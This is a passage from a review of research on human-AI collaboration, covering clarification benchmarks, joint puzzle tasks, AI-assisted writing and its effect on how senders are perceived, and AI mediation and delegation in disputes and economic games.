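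A follow-up builds on what the other participant has said, as in "Can you make it longer?" Users make more follow-ups because the goal is theirs, but the dialogues between people show that an assistant can share the initiative.

Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, the chance that a user would correct the model or rephrase a request was 12% at first and 30% right after they had done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Early misunderstandings may make later ones more likely, but a hard or badly worded request could also cause repeated misunderstandings.

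Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat to test whether models ask questions when they should. Each request calls for a clarifying question, a follow-up, or just an answer. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They scored 96% on requests that needed only an answer and 2% on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when a separate program told it when to ask a question and which kind to ask.

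The 2% figure depends partly on how the benchmark defines a correct response. The same kind of program chose the items by predicting what users would do next, and its predictions were only moderately accurate. According to the benchmark, "What causes tailbone pain?" calls for a clarifying question, but many people would rather see a list of common causes first.

### Building a pattern together

The benchmark that Poelitz and colleagues published in February 2026 tests common ground through a joint task. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces, and a Worker has 24 pieces, many of which look alike. The Helper has to explain by text chat which piece goes where. In some pairs, the Helper can also see the Worker's board.

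Forty people, half as Helpers and half as Workers, each did a practice puzzle and four more puzzles with GPT-4.1. The puzzles reused the same pieces, so a pair could develop shorthand and become faster. The researchers counted correct patterns, words and turns, and compared the phrases each partner used for the pieces. GPT-5.2 labelled each message as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance.

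Pairs completed significantly more patterns when the Helper could see the board, but they did not become more accurate with practice in either condition. In earlier studies, human pairs talked more to make up for lacking a shared view. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about the same number of words in both conditions, and they did less to clarify and repair misunderstandings without the shared view.

The chat logs suggest why. When one participant asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece without asking them to describe the board. Another participant told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. People also used short phrases such as "spiral in top left", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating full descriptions of colour and pattern.

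The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view. It did not pair people with each other, so the comparison with human pairs relies on older experiments, many of which used speech.

In a September follow-up, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) replayed turns from these puzzles with newer models. GPT-5 asked for clarification most often, after 16.7% of instructions, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.5, the newest model, and 3.5% for GPT-4.1. The researchers also asked the models separately how sure they were about each piece. Vague instructions made the models much less sure. Adding look-alike pieces barely lowered their confidence, although it raised the error rate from 19% to 50%.

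In the same study, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the Helper's point of view and decided whether to accept what GPT-4.1 had done. Different groups saw different versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
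| The description, with doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell correct placements from wrong ones. Of the changes to the message, expressing doubt where the model was wrong helped them most, but the researchers used the right answers to decide where to add it, and a real system wouldn't have those. The model's own uncertainty didn't predict its errors on these turns, so doubt based on it made people reject many correct placements. A plain description worked better than doubt based on the model's uncertainty and added only about five words to the message.

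### Separating two abilities

A model with these weaknesses can still be a useful partner. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Most people answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, people's accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

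To find out who gained, Riedl and Weidmann used a method from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If their ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The researchers gave every person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and gave every question a separate difficulty for each condition.

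Suppose Ana and Ben each get two of three equally hard questions right alone. With the same model, Ana then gets eight of nine right and Ben gets five. They have the same estimated solo ability, but Ana's estimated collaborative ability is higher. Because about 20 people answered each question, the method can adjust for someone getting easy questions by luck. Three solo answers per person are still very few, so the method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and the researchers draw conclusions only about the whole group.

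A statistical model that treated solving problems alone and solving them with AI as separate abilities predicted unseen answers better than one that assumed a single ability. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34, which suggests that skill at solving problems alone is only a rough guide to doing well with AI. However, the correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability the researchers could measure more precisely. Collaborative ability therefore seems partly separate from solo ability, but it is uncertain how much.

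People who did badly alone gained most. This is partly because the best solo performers had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions.

Copying can't easily explain the gain with Llama, because Llama alone did worse than people alone. People also improved on questions the models couldn't solve by themselves. In a second dataset, people who received AI advice but couldn't discuss it did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may help people overcome a model's mistakes, although the second dataset also used different tasks.

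But Llama may contribute more to a conversation than its 39% suggests. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired the same model with simulated users on questions from the same collection, and 71% of the final answers were correct. The simulated users may have helped, but so may the chance to reason over several turns.

### Perspective-taking in prompts

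Riedl and Weidmann then asked why some people collaborate better. They had GPT-4.1 score each user's prompts for signs that the user was considering what the AI knew and could do. For example, a user might tell the model that it can't see a diagram, then describe the diagram, instead of just pasting in the question.

Users with higher perspective-taking scores did better with AI, but the scores did not reliably predict how well people did alone. The link between scores and performance was stronger with AI than alone, by 0.65, though the 95% range (0.02 to 1.26) barely excluded zero. A narrower measure of perspective-taking showed a clearer difference. The estimate for solo work was also positive (0.40), but its range included zero, so perspective-taking may still have some connection with solo performance.

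When a user showed more perspective-taking than usual, the model's reply also tended to be better. Long experience with chatbots can't explain this on its own, because a user's experience doesn't change from one question to the next. But the perspective-taking score comes from the same prompt that the model answers, so a clear, complete prompt could earn a high score and a good reply even if the user never thought about what the model knew. The researchers controlled for the length, editing and spelling of prompts, and they acknowledge that they can't establish cause. Human raters also agreed poorly about how much perspective-taking a conversation showed, so it is hard to measure.

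### Does the model adapt to the user?

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that users adapt to the AI but current models don't yet adapt to users. If a model adjusted its help to each user, they argue, different users should see unusually large gains on different questions. They looked for this pattern in the answers across three levels of difficulty and found no sign of it, though they could have missed a small effect.

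This inference is weak. A model that adapted equally well to everyone would raise everyone's accuracy and leave no such pattern. Multiple-choice scores also don't capture a lot of adaptation. GPT-4o could have explained a question more simply to a beginner than to an expert, and both might then have chosen the right option. The two models also date from 2024, so the result provides little evidence about current models.

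Conversation logs give more direct evidence. In the puzzle study, participants adopted the piece numbers GPT-4.1 used, while GPT-4.1 kept its own long descriptions and forgot a correction. The numbers are a slightly unfair example because the model needed them to move the pieces. Poelitz and colleagues mention two other studies from 2026 in which people and models settled on the same terms. Models can evidently pick up a user's wording, but GPT-4.1 was less dependable at remembering corrections and checking that it had understood.

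Records of everyday work also show that users direct much of it. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real sessions with coding agents by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. A model still rated most of the sessions as largely successful. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found that people led most of the work across 249,834 conversations. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as conversations about passing tasks. Users seem to put in more effort when mistakes would be serious, but this doesn't show how much a model adapts to them.

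### When the model asks first

If models ask too little, one remedy is to make them ask more. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 180 people making everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half received one after answering two questions about their preferences.

Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, a user might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, and the recommended lock would be one they could install but would take two weeks to arrive, when the brief allowed one.

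| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more likely to accept recommendations in general, but hardly better at telling good ones from bad ones. Whether this is harmful depends on how often the model is wrong. At these rates, if 90 of 100 recommendations were correct, people would accept about 14 more good ones and 1 more faulty one. If only a third were correct, as in the experiment, they would accept about 5 more good ones and 9 more faulty ones.

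People were most likely to miss faults in matters they had just discussed. After answering the assistant's questions, they accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in something it had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Answering a question may make the matter feel settled, or people may look less closely at text that suits their preferences. The study can't separate these explanations.

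The questions did reduce the share of recommendations that people wanted to change for reasons of taste, from 19% to 11%. But Zheng and colleagues had prepared all the recommendations in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking questions would lead a real model to make fewer mistakes. If a model asked Ines how many testers she had, it could use her answer to correct the plan itself, a benefit this experiment couldn't measure.

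### Modelling the user over time

A model might also become a better partner by inferring more about the user. Gong and colleagues took four methods that had raised GPT-4o's or Llama-3.1-8B's scores on theory-of-mind tests and tried them in conversation. With simulated users, none of the methods significantly improved results in mathematics, physics, coding or editing. In emotional support, the prompting methods gave GPT-4o small but significant gains. One of them also helped Llama, but further training lowered its ratings for ethics. When 100 people talked with the different versions about personal problems, the improvements were often too small for them to notice.

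*ToM-SWE* (2025) had much better results with a coding agent. A second agent inferred the user's goals and preferences, remembered them between sessions and advised the first. On tasks with a simulated user and a history of earlier sessions, the system succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 18.1% for OpenHands, an existing agent. Professional developers who used it in their daily work for three weeks found it useful 86% of the time. The success rates come from a benchmark that the same researchers introduced, and the 86% reflects the developers' own judgement. Still, this is the best evidence here that modelling users can improve the result as well as their experience.

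The two studies' results may differ because their tasks required different things. The answer to a physics question is the same whoever asks it, so knowing more about the user can improve the explanation but not the answer. The right response to a request to write code "the usual way", however, depends on what the user usually does. By the same reasoning, a model that remembered that Mark works alone would give Ines a better schedule. A model that only recognised her stress might write a kinder introduction but still give her a bad schedule.

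Larger groups have more people and agents to keep track of. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, argues that people need to understand what the machine knows and the machine needs to understand what people know. Making either side more capable doesn't create this mutual understanding. The review also notes that an AI agent may have nothing at stake, while a person remains accountable for the outcome. If the launch fails because Mark ran out of time, Ines will have to explain the schedule to the client.

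## When a model writes, mediates or decides between people

A model that advises Ines can affect Mark only through what she does with the advice. It affects him more directly if it writes her messages to him, helps them settle their argument about the date, or negotiates with him on her behalf.

| Role | Whose feelings and values the model must read | Who bears the cost of a misreading |
|---|---|---|
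| Drafting messages | What the sender means, and how the recipient will take it | The sender, whose name is on the message, and the recipient, whom it may hurt or mislead |
| Mediating | Those of both sides | Both sides, but especially the one that the model understands less well |
| Acting for someone | Those of the person it represents, and what the other party considers fair | The person it represents, who has to live with the result, and the other party, who may not have agreed to deal with a model |

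Ines can reject bad advice before it does any harm, but Mark can't correct a draft he never sees. If the model has misread something, he will think the mistake is hers when he gets the message.

### What a recipient thinks of the sender

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps suggest. They had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text and randomly chose who would see suggestions. Smart replies made up 14% of all messages, and having them available increased messages per minute by 10%.

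People rated partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. Access to smart replies was assigned at random, so the result can't simply be due to friendlier people choosing to use them. But the more people *believed* their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Suspicion may have made people dislike their partners, or people may have suspected a machine because their partner already seemed cold.

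A second experiment with 291 pairs suggests that the wording of the suggestions matters more than the use of AI. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's usual ones did, but Google's did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

When recipients know a message was written with AI, they penalize longer messages more. In a 2025 study, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals versions of a congratulatory message written with different amounts of AI help. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% considered a supervisor sincere after light use of AI, but only 40–52% did after heavy use. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to 69–73%.

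These figures measure how people perceived a sample message, not what happened between real managers and their staff. The researchers also highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited, according to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*. Employees normally have to guess whether AI was used, and Cardon notes that people in earlier research had trouble telling AI text from human text.

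Participants judged their own use of AI much more leniently. Cardon attributes this to people assuming that they check their own drafts carefully but that a manager wouldn't bother to. Ines might therefore see nothing wrong with an AI-written apology that Mark would find insulting.

An apology also gives the recipient evidence about the sender. Suppose Mark thinks Ines is equally likely to be considerate or inconsiderate, and that a considerate colleague would apologise 80% of the time and an inconsiderate one 20% of the time. Her apology makes him 80% confident that she is considerate. If AI makes apologising so easy that 60% of inconsiderate colleagues would do it, his confidence rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found a similar effect in hypothetical scenarios, where people inferred less about a sender's character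 from a message labelled as AI-assisted, whether it apologised or blamed someone. An AI label could therefore weaken an apology but also make an accusation less damaging to the accuser's reputation.

### When the recipient doesn't know

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied what readers infer when nobody mentions AI. People in Britain wrote paragraphs about political issues. A model then wrote another paragraph from each writer's own text, notes or level of agreement, which the writer could edit. Readers rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing which ones a model had written.

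On 100-point scales, AI-assisted writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry, but also 4.5 points more extreme. The impressions still changed when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph, but they changed less.

The researchers also measured behaviour by giving each reader 20p, some of which they could give to a writer. The writer would get three times that amount and could return a share. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The increase was 2.49p where AI had changed readers' impressions most and 0.58p where it had changed them least. This benefited the writers, but readers had been given no better reason to trust them.

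Writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Warning them about the distortion made no reliable difference. Generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to preserve the writer's position best roughly halved the exaggeration. But this also made writers seem less clear and confident, and the share who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%, so developers have little commercial reason to fix the problem.

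Losing signs of anger could matter even more in private messages than in political paragraphs, though the two may work differently. Ines could tell from Mark's "Fine, do it your way" that something was wrong. If a model had rewritten it as "Sounds good, happy to support the new date!", he would have seemed friendlier, but she might never have asked about the testing.

### Whose style a draft follows

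AI suggestions can also pull people towards another culture's way of writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts in English, some of them with autocomplete suggestions. When the task was an email asking for leave, a statistical classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time without AI and 60% of the time with it. Across all the tasks, suggestions moved Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse. They also cut the average task time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans.

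A more recent experiment, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), shows that the influence can go either way. The researchers had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a boss in their own language to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted expressions such as apologies and polite request forms per 100 words. The table shows how the count changed from the email that people wrote alone.

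| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing changed most when the draft didn't suit their culture. This is nearly inevitable if people keep most of a draft, because an unfamiliar style is further from how they would have written. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, depending on the group and the style. The researchers also chose drafts that contrasted strongly in style, so ordinary drafts would probably cause smaller changes.

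The study did not measure how a boss would react. A Japanese manager might find the direct email rude, or might make allowances if everyone in the office used the same tool. The analysis also excluded anyone who hadn't asked for both drafts, which was 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of those Americans said they wanted to write what they really felt.

### Finding words that a group can accept

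A mediator has to understand at least two people, but it hears both sides of a conflict, unlike a chatbot that validates one user's account. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
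2. One language model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

In the experiments, members also ranked some of the statements themselves. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted vote contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed, more than good prose did.

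To see why, suppose Ines, Mark and their manager are choosing between launching early (A), launching early only if a test finds no lost data (B), and keeping the old date (C).

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | B | C |
| Mark | C | B | A |
| Manager | B | A | C |

Only the manager puts B first, but B beats both A and C by two votes to one, so it wins under the Schulze method, one of the voting rules the system can use. If the model wrongly predicted that Mark would rank A above B, A would win instead, and most of the harm would fall on him.

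According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time. Groups also ended up less divided on the issues. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, while its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight.

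The same paper reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, in which people reason together as equals. A group might benefit more from understanding why its members disagree than from a statement they all accept. Supporters can answer that members still write their own opinions and criticisms, and that the system uses the dissenting ones.

### Settling a dispute and repairing a relationship

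In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediation in a dispute between a buyer and a seller, a harder and more hostile setting than agreeing on a policy statement. In their role-play, the buyer believes the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey for a sick nephew, and the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has left the other a bad review. They argue about a refund, the reviews and apologies.

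The sellers were 164 people from the United States, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, a human mediator without professional training, or no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Chances to intervene used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Human | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | Not applicable |

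The differences in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. The AI's clearest benefit was in tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI's interventions to 0.18 after them. It didn't fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. To check whether people simply calm down after a heated moment, the researchers also had a model mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly after those points either.

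Another model scored these emotions, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58 for anger but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The scores also measured the emotion in what sellers wrote rather than what they felt. A seller answering a concrete proposal may write more calmly while still being furious.

The AI mediator may also have helped people find better deals. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues. Hale and Gratch calculated the room for a mutually useful trade as

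integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' priorities

The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund. A seller with the group's average priorities would also care most about the refund, which gives a potential of just 0.08. A seller who put 70 points on removing the bad review and 10 on each other issue would have a potential of 0.59, because the seller could give a refund in return for a better reputation. When the potential was high, pairs with an AI mediator tended to score more total points than pairs with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

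These results don't show that anyone reconciled. In one case, the AI suggested that the buyer post a brief apology and that the seller then remove a review and offer store credit. The scoring counts such an apology as a gain for the seller, but an apology in return for store credit is weak evidence of regret. The buyer was also a model, so there was no relationship to repair. Even between people, a deal is an agreement about what each will do, not about who was wrong. Mark could accept two more days for testing and still believe that Ines doesn't respect him.

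Some systems try to prepare people before they meet to negotiate. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested one in two studies, with 38 and 22 participants, using a conflict between roommates. The studies relied on what participants reported right after the session, such as whether they saw the other side's perspective. The researchers did not follow them into a real negotiation, so they don't know whether the preparation led to better agreements or relationships.

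### Letting a model decide for you

Even with a fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit on mediation at scale and explores having AI representatives deliberate for people. This saves the most effort, but Ines loses the chance to notice that the model has misunderstood her before it commits her to something.

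*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, January 2026) reports two experiments on what people consider acceptable when a model acts for somebody. The experiments used two standard economic games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to take what is offered. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing.

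In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way that either a person or a model acting for a person could divide £10. In the second, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject various offers. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The table shows how ratings changed when a model replaced a person, with statistically significant changes in bold.

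| Share offered to the other player, out of 10 | Model makes the division | Person rejects a model's offer | Model rejects a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **−0.10** | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | **−0.17** | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | **−0.21** | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | **−0.20** | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 7 | **−0.10** | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| 10 | +0.07 | **+0.17** | −0.01 |

People judged an equal split the most appropriate choice for both a person and a model, but they judged selfish divisions more harshly when a model made them. The differences were small compared with the 0.67 gap between neighbouring answers on the four-point scale.

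People must object to more than selfishness, because the equal split lost almost as much approval as any selfish one. They may dislike handing over the decision at all, however fair the result. They also found it more acceptable to reject a model's generous offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such offers seem unfair to the person the model represents. A model can therefore offend people by giving away too much of its user's money as well as too little.

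People didn't mind a model rejecting unfair offers for someone. But when asked about reactions to broken norms, several models predicted punishment more often than people did. A model with this tendency might reject an offer of 3 that its user would rather have accepted.

Both experiments measured norms, not behaviour. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others would say. The pattern in the table is quite different from the one in earlier work by Borthakur and colleagues, which Niszczota and Antoniou cite. In that work, players rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, and high offers less often.

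Delegation might also change what people are willing to do to others. Niszczota and Antoniou use a simple formula for the cost of breaking a norm. For someone who gives less than the norm in the dictator game, it becomes

satisfaction = amount kept − γ × (norm − amount given)²

where γ is how much breaking the norm bothers the person. With £10 to divide, a norm of £5 and a γ of 0.25, the best choice is to give £3. If using a model made the person feel less responsible and halved γ, the best choice would be to give £1. The recipient would lose £2, even if the model carried out its instructions perfectly. The experiments didn't test this, though the researchers cite evidence that people use machines to shift blame for unfavourable offers.

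### Helping people to support each other

AI assistance might do more good when it helps someone who is already trying to be kind. In *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026), the psychologist Amit Goldenberg describes a comparison of people and GPT-4 at reappraisal, which means finding a less painful way to see an event. For example, someone whose friend forgot a promised birthday dinner could consider that the friend may have had a busy week, and that her offer still shows she cares. Participants rated GPT-4's reappraisals as better than 80% of the human ones, though the advantage shrank when they knew which ones came from AI.

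Goldenberg suggests offering such wording to volunteers on grief and addiction hotlines, who sometimes freeze and end a conversation because they don't know what to say. This is a sensible use, but the study compared written replies and didn't test them with volunteers or callers.

*One Question, Four Voices* (2026) compared advice that other caregivers online, physicians, ChatGPT and a chatbot called CareGPT gave to people looking after relatives with Alzheimer's disease. Both chatbots were consistently polite, scoring about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the other caregivers. The caregivers tied their sympathy more closely to concrete experience. The researchers measured only the text of the replies, and leave open whether caregivers value consistent politeness or benefit from it.

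People who practise with AI may also carry what they learn into conversations without it. In *Exploring nursing students’ experiences of using generative AI for emotional intelligence learning*, one student said AI would change how they comforted people because their old way hadn't worked. The same student considered AI unreliable in clinical settings because patients differ so much. Interviews like these can suggest a benefit but can't establish that patients felt better supported.

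A nurse who practises with AI still has to listen and choose the words, which avoids some of the problems with AI-written messages. Reading out an AI suggestion during a hotline call is riskier, because a caller who realises what the volunteer is doing may feel that nobody was listening. A hotline could test whether the help outweighs that risk by giving suggestions to randomly chosen volunteers, then comparing them with the other volunteers on how many calls end early and how callers are doing a week later.
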